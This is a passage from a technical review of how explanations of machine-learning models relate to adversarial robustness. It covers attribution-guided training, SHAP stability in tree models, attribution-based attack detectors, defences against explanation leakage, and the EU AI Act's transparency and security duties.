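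They support the method with a theoretical lower bound on how much an attacker must change an image. The bound divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and a wrong one by the size of the gradient, leaving out the spurious features. But training only makes the model's sensitivity to those features small, and many small sensitivities add up. Suppose the model is linear, the gap is 1 and the sensitivities to the useful features sum to 5. Leaving out the spurious features gives a bound of 1/5, or 0.2. But if there are 1,000 spurious features with a sensitivity of 0.01 each, an attacker who can change every feature needs to move each by only 1/15, or about 0.07.

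Gniewkowski (2025), in *Rigorous Evaluation*, measured both robustness and where attributions fell. He applied Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, to ResNet-152, a large network trained on ImageNet, and calculated the share of attribution inside the box that annotators had drawn around the object. A low share suggests that the network recognises the object from its surroundings. In one case he recounts from earlier work, the attribution for "rugby ball" was on the players, and hiding the ball hardly affected the network's confidence.

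He then fine-tuned the network on the 20 classes with the lowest shares, using the objective

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(f(x),y) + 0.30\,\max\big(p(y \mid x_{\text{bg}}) - m,\ 0\big) + \frac{0.15}{HW}\sum_{u,v}(1-M_{uv})\,S_{uv}.$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises the network if its confidence in the label is above $m$ when the object is hidden and only the background $x_{\text{bg}}$ remains. The third penalises attribution outside the box, where $S$ is the $H \times W$ attribution map and $M$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside.

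Fine-tuning raised the average share of attribution inside the box from 21.2% to 28.3%, with gains in 19 of the 20 classes. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.8% to 91.8%. Accuracy under Square Attack, the black-box random search, improved:

| Largest change to any pixel | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.9% | 52.7% |
| 4/255 | 16.4% | 22.2% |
| 8/255 | 4.1% | 5.1% |

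The benefit nearly disappears at the largest budget, and both networks fail under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes white-box ones. So most images presumably still have adversarial versions within the budget, and fine-tuning mainly made them harder for a random search to find.

Attributions may not have caused even this improvement. Gniewkowski describes the map $S$ as "detached", which normally means that training treats it as a constant, so a penalty on it can't change the network's weights. If the code matches the description, the only added term with any effect was the background penalty, which uses the annotators' boxes but no attributions.

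Fine-tuning itself could also have helped. The training images came from only 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which may have made the network less likely to choose any of the other 980. An attacker who wants any wrong label would then have fewer easy targets. Fine-tuning on the same images without the penalties would show how much this mattered.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* separates the effect of changing the training images from the effect of changing the attributions. The images show items of clothing on photographic backgrounds, with a shortcut that usually gives away the class during training but is useless in the test. The shortcut is a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. The researchers compared four kinds of extra training:

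- showing the model the object without its background;
- discouraging confident predictions when the object is missing;
- penalising attribution outside the object;
- making the attribution map match the object's outline.

Showing the model the object alone worked best for robustness, raising accuracy without the shortcut by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The two methods that constrained attributions raised it by at most 1.6 points, but they increased the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points, much more than the other methods did. Discouraging confidence when the object is missing, which is close to Gniewkowski's background penalty, rarely improved robustness.

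This experiment tested robustness to a misleading shortcut and involved no attacker searching for small changes. It still shows that a developer can move the attributions onto the object while changing the model's behaviour much less.

More robust models didn't reliably have more faithful explanations either. The researchers measured fidelity with a variant of the deletion test. In one setting, the background matched the class in 95% of training images. Extra training that showed the object alone made ResNet-18 more accurate and more reliant on the object, but fidelity fell for all six explainers, including LIME and SHAP. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, the extra training improved fidelity more often.

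This may be partly because a model with an obvious weakness is easy to explain. If a network relies on a coloured square, an explainer can identify the square, and removing it will change the prediction. An attacker can exploit the same square. A more robust network may combine evidence from a shirt's collar, sleeves and outline, so removing any one of them has little effect on the prediction. A short list of important features then describes the network less well, even though its behaviour has improved.

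When the researchers combined all four methods to correct for the coloured square, the explanations looked better than before but were less faithful. They suggest this was because the explanations moved towards the object more than the model's behaviour did, and the model was still partly sensitive to the square.

### Stable predictions and stable explanations

Explanations also differ in stability, which here means how little they change when an attacker slightly alters the input. Stability isn't the same as fidelity.

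For smooth models, robustness and stability have a common source. Suppose a model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the size of a change $\delta$ to the input. A SHAP score is an average of differences between two outputs, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. With fixed baseline values, each of these outputs can change by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so

$$|\phi_i(x+\delta) - \phi_i(x)| \le 2L\|\delta\|.$$

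Lowering $L$ therefore limits how far an attacker can move either the output or its explanation. This fits the observation that gradient-based explanations are less sensitive on adversarially trained networks, which *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites from Yeh and colleagues.

An attack can change a model's explanation without changing its label. If an attack lowers the predicted probability of malware from 0.95 to 0.70, the label stays the same, but the sum of the SHAP scores falls by 0.25 because that sum equals the prediction minus the baseline output. If it lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, the label flips, although the sum falls by only 0.02.

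Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured both properties for two types of tree model, random forests and XGBoost. A random forest averages many decision trees, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. Their robustness score is the model's average accuracy as the attack budget rises from zero to a maximum $\varepsilon_{\max}$. Their stability score is

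$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{D(\varepsilon)}{D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon,$$

where $D(\varepsilon)$ is the average change in the SHAP scores after an attack with budget $\varepsilon$. Higher is better for both scores.

They emphasise a case in which XGBoost only appears robust and has unstable explanations. On phishing web addresses, its robustness score was 0.980 against ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients, but only 0.362 against Square Attack, which doesn't need gradients. Its explanation stability score was only 0.111. ZOO does poorly because XGBoost's output is flat between the points where its trees split, so ZOO usually measures a gradient of zero and can't tell how to change the input.

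Using Square Attack for both scores gives a fairer comparison:

| Data | Robustness: random forest | Robustness: XGBoost | Stability: random forest | Stability: XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 0.793 | 0.362 | 0.230 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network intrusion) | 0.184 | 0.299 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 0.482 | 0.460 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.492 | 0.438 | 0.093 | 0.176 |

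On the phishing data, the random forest was more robust and had more stable explanations. On UNSW-NB15 it was less robust but had more stable explanations, and on HIKARI-2021 it was more robust but had less stable ones. Neither property predicted the other across the four datasets, though four comparisons between two types of model aren't many.

The stability score also has a serious limitation, which Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge. It compares each change with the change at the largest budget, so it measures how gradually the explanation changes, not how much. An explanation that changes in proportion to the budget scores 0.5, however large the total change is. With the ten budgets they used, an explanation that changes fully at the smallest non-zero budget and then stays the same scores about 0.056, which was XGBoost's score on HIKARI-2021 under ZOO.

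The sizes of the changes are also hard to compare. On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost's SHAP scores changed about ten times as much as the random forest's, but XGBoost's are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probabilities. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by at most a quarter as much, and by much less when the model is confident. After conversion, the tenfold gap might shrink to 2.5-fold or even reverse.

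The researchers used TreeSHAP, which is exact for both the original and the altered input, so the changes in the explanations come from the model. These results are therefore not evidence that explanations become inaccurate under attack.

Adversarial training could test more directly whether robustness and stability improve together. Retraining on examples from Square Attack raised XGBoost's robustness score on the phishing data from 0.372 to 0.755 but lowered the random forest's from 0.769 to 0.720. The study reports only robustness for the retrained models, so the test would also require measuring the stability of their explanations.

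### Detecting attacks with attributions

Attributions can help defend a model without retraining it, because an altered input can have an unusual explanation. Yang and colleagues built a detector for attacked images that scores each feature by setting it to zero in turn. These scores tend to be more spread out on attacked images, perhaps because the attack has moved the image to a region where small changes have large effects on the model's output.

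The detector measures the spread of the scores as the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles. This measure doesn't work well when the attack makes the model very confident in the wrong answer, so Yang and colleagues repeated the calculation for neurons in the network's middle layers and trained a simple classifier to combine the results.

This simple deletion method worked better for detection than the other explainers tested, including Integrated Gradients. Defenders, like attackers, may not need the explainer with the best theoretical properties.

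The table shows results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is the share of attacked images that the detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. C&W's confidence setting controls how strongly the model favors the wrong class, and Boundary Attack is a black-box attack that uses only the model's predicted labels.

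| Attack used to train the detector | Attack used to test it | AUC | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | C&W | 0.995 | 86% |
| C&W | Boundary Attack | 0.994 | 82% |
| C&W | PGD | 0.879 | 21% |
| C&W | FGSM | 0.796 | 4% |
| C&W, mixed confidence | C&W, high confidence | 0.988 | 87% |
| C&W, mixed confidence | C&W, mixed confidence | 0.840 | 25% |
| C&W, mixed confidence | C&W, low confidence | 0.711 | 12% |

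The detector works very well when the defender knows the attack in advance. It caught 86% of attacked images when trained on the exact attack, but only 12% when trained on mixed-confidence attacks. This comparison assumes that the first and last rows use the same attacked images, which seems to be the case because one rival detector has identical results on both.

False alarms are a problem even in the best case. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 86% of attacks and flags 1% of clean images, only about 8% of the images it flags will be attacks. That could be acceptable if a flag leads to a quick second check, but not if it blocks a customer.

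Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea to text in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*. They trained a classifier to tell original texts from attacked ones by their SHAP scores. It outperformed the best earlier detectors on two benchmarks, needed few training examples and sometimes worked on a new dataset without retraining. However, computing SHAP scores takes many predictions for each text, so a busy service could need a lot of computing power to use it.

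The biggest weakness of both detectors is that an attacker can adapt to them. Instead of only trying to fool the model, the attacker can look for an altered input $\tilde{x}$ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),y\big) - \lambda D(\tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,\tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. Yang and colleagues make this objection to an earlier detector, which used a second neural network to inspect explanations. They point out that an attacker with full access could fool both networks at once. The same objection applies to their own detector, because it also computes its suspicion score from the image and the model.

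Their main experiments use attacks designed to fool only the image classifier, so the success rates don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it. The detector might still help by forcing such an attacker to make larger changes to the image or use more queries. Testing this would require attacking the classifier and detector together, then comparing the success rate with that of an attack on the classifier alone under the same limits on image changes and queries.

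## Can explanations be given to users without helping attackers?

Explanations can sometimes be given to users without helping attackers, but no known defence achieves this reliably. Withholding explanations doesn't stop an attacker who can compute them from the model's predictions, and noise that misleads an attacker can mislead the user too. One method for rule-based models hides part of the model by adding true but unnecessary conditions to each explanation, but this also makes the explanation less useful to the user. European law doesn't require feature attributions, so companies have a lot of choice in what they give users.

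### Who holds the explanation

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy a model or expose private data. They leave out evasion attacks, but an attacker can get hold of an explanation in the same ways whatever they want it for. The review distinguishes five:

| How the attacker gets the explanation | Example | What could limit it |
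|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | A lender explains each refusal online | Less detail, query limits |
| The attacker computes it | Someone runs LIME on the model's predictions | Limits on predictions |
| Another person's explanation leaks | A thief steals a customer's report | Secure storage, prompt deletion |
| The attacker has inside access | An employee uses the developer's debugging tools | Tighter internal permissions |
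| The owner publishes a simplified copy of the model | A company releases a small decision tree that imitates its model | Testing before release |

Withholding explanations only stops attackers from getting them from the target model. One attack in the review uses explanations to copy image classifiers, and it kept part of its advantage when the attacker had to derive the explanations without the target's help. Evasion attackers can also compute their own explanations, as in LimeAttack.

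If a service withholds explanations, an attacker has to use queries to estimate them. If the service instead runs its model 2,000 times to compute one SHAP explanation and counts that as a single request, the attacker gets information from 2,000 predictions while using only one query. This difference matters most to an attacker who can make few queries. Oksuz and colleagues recommend that researchers report both the number of requests and the number of model runs.

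A released explanation can also help an evasion attack indirectly, by making the model easier to copy. For a linear model, one gradient reveals every weight. In one experiment that the review describes, an attacker needed 1,000 labels to build a copy that classified handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, but only 10 queries when the service returned gradients. The attacker can then develop an attack on the copy without sending more queries to the target, although the attack may work less well on the target.

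### Publishing an explainer and releasing explanations

A researcher who publishes a better explainer makes it available to everyone, including people who attack models whose owners have never released an explanation. A company that explains its model's decisions reveals information about that one model, which could help an attacker even if the explainer is old and mediocre.

Oksuz and colleagues define the effect of releasing explanations as

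$$\Delta = M(\text{predictions and explanations}) - M(\text{predictions only}),$$

where $M$ is the attack's success and the attacker has the same background knowledge and query budget in both cases. A better public explainer can raise the second term, because attackers can run it on the predictions themselves. Suppose an attack succeeds 40% of the time without released explanations and 70% with them, so releasing them adds 30 points. If a new explainer lets attackers reach 60% on their own, releasing the same explanations adds only 10. The company now has less reason to withhold them, even though its model has become easier to attack.

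A company that already releases explanations could also switch to a more accurate explainer. This case is closest to the original claim, and the review did not find that more faithful explanations always leak more. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped one copying attack on two image datasets but were less effective on CIFAR-10. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the effect depends on whether the explanation preserves the particular information the attack needs. A company worried about small changes to continuous features might therefore do better to release SHAP scores than gradients, though that choice could be worse against an attacker who resets features to their baseline values.

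### Coarser and noisier explanations

The simplest defence is to remove detail from an explanation before releasing it. A lender could list the three main reasons for a refusal and leave out their scores. But even a short list can contain all the information an attack needs, since changing one top-ranked input was usually enough to get past Mangiacapre and colleagues' detector. Hiding whether each score is positive or negative seems more effective, because Quan and colleagues' gradient-guided attack did much worse without the signs. But a refused applicant also needs the signs to know whether, for example, their savings counted for or against them.

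Adding noise to explanations hinders attackers only if they can't average it away. Suppose two features score 0.30 and 0.20, and the service adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each. A single noisy explanation ranks them in the wrong order 36% of the time. If the service draws new noise for every request, an attacker who averages 100 explanations of the same input gets the order wrong only about 0.02% of the time. The service could return the same noisy explanation each time an input is repeated, but the attacker could then average the explanations of many slightly different inputs.

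How well noise works depends heavily on the attack. Oksuz and colleagues report that DeepLeak tested clipping, masking and noise on explanations of image classifiers. These defences reduced leaks about which records were in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. In another study, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of an attacker's copied model by only 0.49 percentage points on one dataset and 0.65 on another. Neither result is much evidence about evasion, where an attacker may need to find only one or two weak features.

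Protecting the predictions alone isn't enough either. The MemGuard defence adds noise to a model's predicted probabilities to hide which records were in its training data. It leaves explanations unchanged, so attackers who also received explanations could still tell members from non-members with an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885.

### Query limits

A query limit slows attackers whether they receive explanations or compute their own, but explanations make the limit less effective. If a service allows 50 queries per account, an attack that takes 1,000 queries needs 20 accounts. If released explanations cut the number of queries tenfold, roughly as they did early in Quan and colleagues' attacks on images, the attack needs only two accounts. Oksuz and colleagues note that an attack with few queries can look like ordinary use, so a system that flags unusually heavy traffic may miss it.

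Limiting queries is more practical when each query takes the attacker time or effort. A loan applicant usually has to give a real identity and wait for a decision, so trying 100 versions of an application would be slow and conspicuous. Someone testing messages against a spam filter can open new accounts much more easily, and a tight limit would also hinder legitimate users who send many messages.

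### Faithful explanations that reveal less

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents Faithful Defense, a method meant to protect rule-based models without making their explanations false. A rule might be "refuse if income is below 5,000". The simplest faithful explanation is the rule that the applicant met, but an attacker can then learn what happens to everyone else who meets it. Faithful Defense adds other conditions that are true of the applicant, so the explanation covers fewer people.

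Let $R$ be the conditions in the rule and $A$ the extra ones. The method chooses $A$ to solve

$$\min_{A}\ \text{supp}(R \cup A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |A| \le l,$$

where $\text{supp}$ counts the training records that meet every condition and $l$ limits the length of the explanation. Suppose 200 records have an income below 5,000. If 120 of those people rent their homes and 30 are 20 or younger, the method would add age. The explanation becomes "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". It is still true that the model refuses everyone who fits this description, but an attacker can no longer tell that it also refuses older people with the same income. If a later applicant fits an explanation that the system has already given, the system repeats it and reveals nothing new.

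Finding the best conditions is NP-hard, but adding them greedily always excludes at least 63% as many records as the best choice would, and usually takes less than 0.1 seconds.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets against attackers who made up to 2,000 queries and trained a copy of the model. On two of the datasets, the method usually made the copies less accurate than revealing the original rules or adding conditions at random did. In some tests, the attackers did about as badly as attackers who received no explanations. The method's advantage was less clear on the third dataset.

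They also compared Faithful Defense with LIME, treating LIME's explanations as rules. Some people met LIME's conditions for a refusal although the model wouldn't refuse them, which gave LIME false positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% on the three datasets. Faithful Defense had no false positives. These rates don't show that LIME's scores were wrong, because the scores are only meant to show which conditions mattered in one prediction, not to guarantee the same outcome for other people. Zhong and colleagues left SHAP out because it gives only scores, which can't be used as rules.

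In one set of tests, Faithful Defense protected the model at least as well as LIME for the first 1,000 queries, but sometimes slightly worse after that. Zhong and colleagues attribute the weaker protection to attackers being able to use faithful explanations directly as part of the copied model. This somewhat supports the idea that accuracy helps attackers, though the attack tested was model copying, and the two kinds of explanation differ in much more than accuracy.

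The protection can also mislead applicants, which these tests don't measure. An applicant who reads "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under" may reasonably conclude that the lender would have approved them at 21, or that it discriminates by age. Neither is true of the rule in the example. The logical explanations in Ignatiev and colleagues' theorem avoid this problem because they contain no unnecessary conditions, whereas Faithful Defense allows them by design. Zhong and colleagues argue that the explanation is still faithful, because the lender could split its rule into one for younger applicants and one for older applicants without changing any decision. That is correct, but it doesn't help an applicant decide what to change.

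In an evasion attack, the extra conditions act as decoys. If the real rule has one condition and the explanation adds three, an attacker who changes one of the four at random has a 25% chance of escaping the rule. An attacker who can test all four separately will find the right one, so the method offers little protection without a query limit.

### EnsembleSHAP and its certificate

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee, but it protects something different. The method explains models that classify many random subsets of an input's features, with the rest masked, and take a majority vote. This voting can already certify a prediction against a limited number of changes. If each vote uses 8 of a text's 40 words, changing one word affects 20% of the votes, so the prediction can't change if the leading label is more than 40 points ahead. Changing two words can affect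 36% of the votes, so the lead would have to be about 73 points.

EnsembleSHAP scores each feature by how often the subsets containing it vote for the winning label:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\big(h(z)=\hat y \mid x_i \in z\big),$$

where $z$ is a random subset, $h(z)$ is its vote, $\hat y$ is the winning label and $d$ is the number of features. The votes already exist, so the scores take only about 0.03 seconds more to compute. Running LIME or KernelSHAP on the whole system could take a million predictions, because each of 1,000 altered copies would need 1,000 votes.

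If an attacker changes up to $T$ features and flips the label, the certificate for the explanation guarantees that at least a certain number of the changed features will be among the top $e$ in the new explanation. The attacker can influence only the votes that include a changed feature, and has to win many of those votes to flip the label, which tends to push the changed features up the ranking. The guarantee makes a successful attack harder to hide, but doesn't prevent one. It also depends on scores for the original input, so someone who has only a suspicious text can't use it to check whether the text was altered.

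EnsembleSHAP may even help an attacker who can delete words. On ordinary film reviews from IMDB, deleting the 10% of words that it ranked highest changed the label 60% of the time, compared with 30% for Shapley values and 6% for LIME. Wang and Jia present this as a test of faithfulness, but it is also a deletion attack. The comparison is uneven because they computed the Shapley and LIME scores for the model that casts the individual votes, but measured changes in the majority vote. They also prove that EnsembleSHAP ranks features in the same order as the whole system's exact Shapley values, so an attacker who uses only the ranking would gain nothing from the exact values.

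### A moving target

Another approach is to change the model's inputs so it can't rely too much on one feature. Sánchez Collado tried this on intrusion detectors for Modbus TCP, an older protocol for industrial equipment. His detectors relied heavily on the address of the device receiving a message, so he used a proxy (a program that relays traffic) to give each connection a random address.

This spread the importance more evenly. For the random forest, the average size of the SHAP score for the address fell only slightly, from 0.021 to 0.019, but the score for the message's payload length rose from 0.002 to 0.014. The forest's accuracy on ordinary traffic fell from 99% to 95%, while a linear classifier's stayed at 100%. Accuracy fell much more for detectors that learn without labelled attacks. One of them, an isolation forest, fell from 87% to 47%.

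The evasion test doesn't support the claim in the dissertation's abstract that this defence can significantly improve robustness. Under attack, the random forest's accuracy was 13% and the linear classifier's was zero. More evenly spread importance was associated with greater robustness in Melis and colleagues' malware detectors, but it evidently wasn't enough here. Sánchez Collado himself concludes that the defence doesn't stop carefully crafted attacks and recommends combining it with adversarial training. In a real substation, the proxy would also add a small delay and could become a single point of failure.

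### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires both transparency and security, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. The main transparency duty, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, requires a provider, such as a company that builds a credit-scoring system, to make the system transparent enough for a deployer, such as a bank, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 doesn't mention feature attributions or require the provider to publish anything.

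Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a separate right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, which includes credit scoring and recruitment.

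Such an explanation might include SHAP scores or a plain account of the main reasons for a refusal. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. That could require more detail than a cautious company would like to give, but not necessarily a score for every feature.

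Article 86 requires disclosure to some potential attackers, because a loan applicant with the right to an explanation may also want to game the model. But applicants are entitled to an explanation of a decision about themselves, not to unlimited explanations of test inputs. Someone trying to get malware past a detector has no such right. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* adds that the right excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, and that other EU or national laws can restrict it.

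Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. The 2024 wording, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, names adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It requires measures against them "where appropriate", and a summary of the European Commission's *Article 15* describes these measures as tailored to the system's risks and context. Article 13 doesn't excuse a provider from addressing attacks, but neither article sets a maximum attack success rate or specifies how detailed an explanation may be.

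These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 15 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

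The date for Article 86 is less clear. The amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Article 86 isn't in the part of the Act that the EU postponed. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* places it among the remedies. But its right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so applicants may have to wait until then to use it. The exemption for older systems could also mean that a private lender with an unchanged model never owes applicants an explanation under this article.
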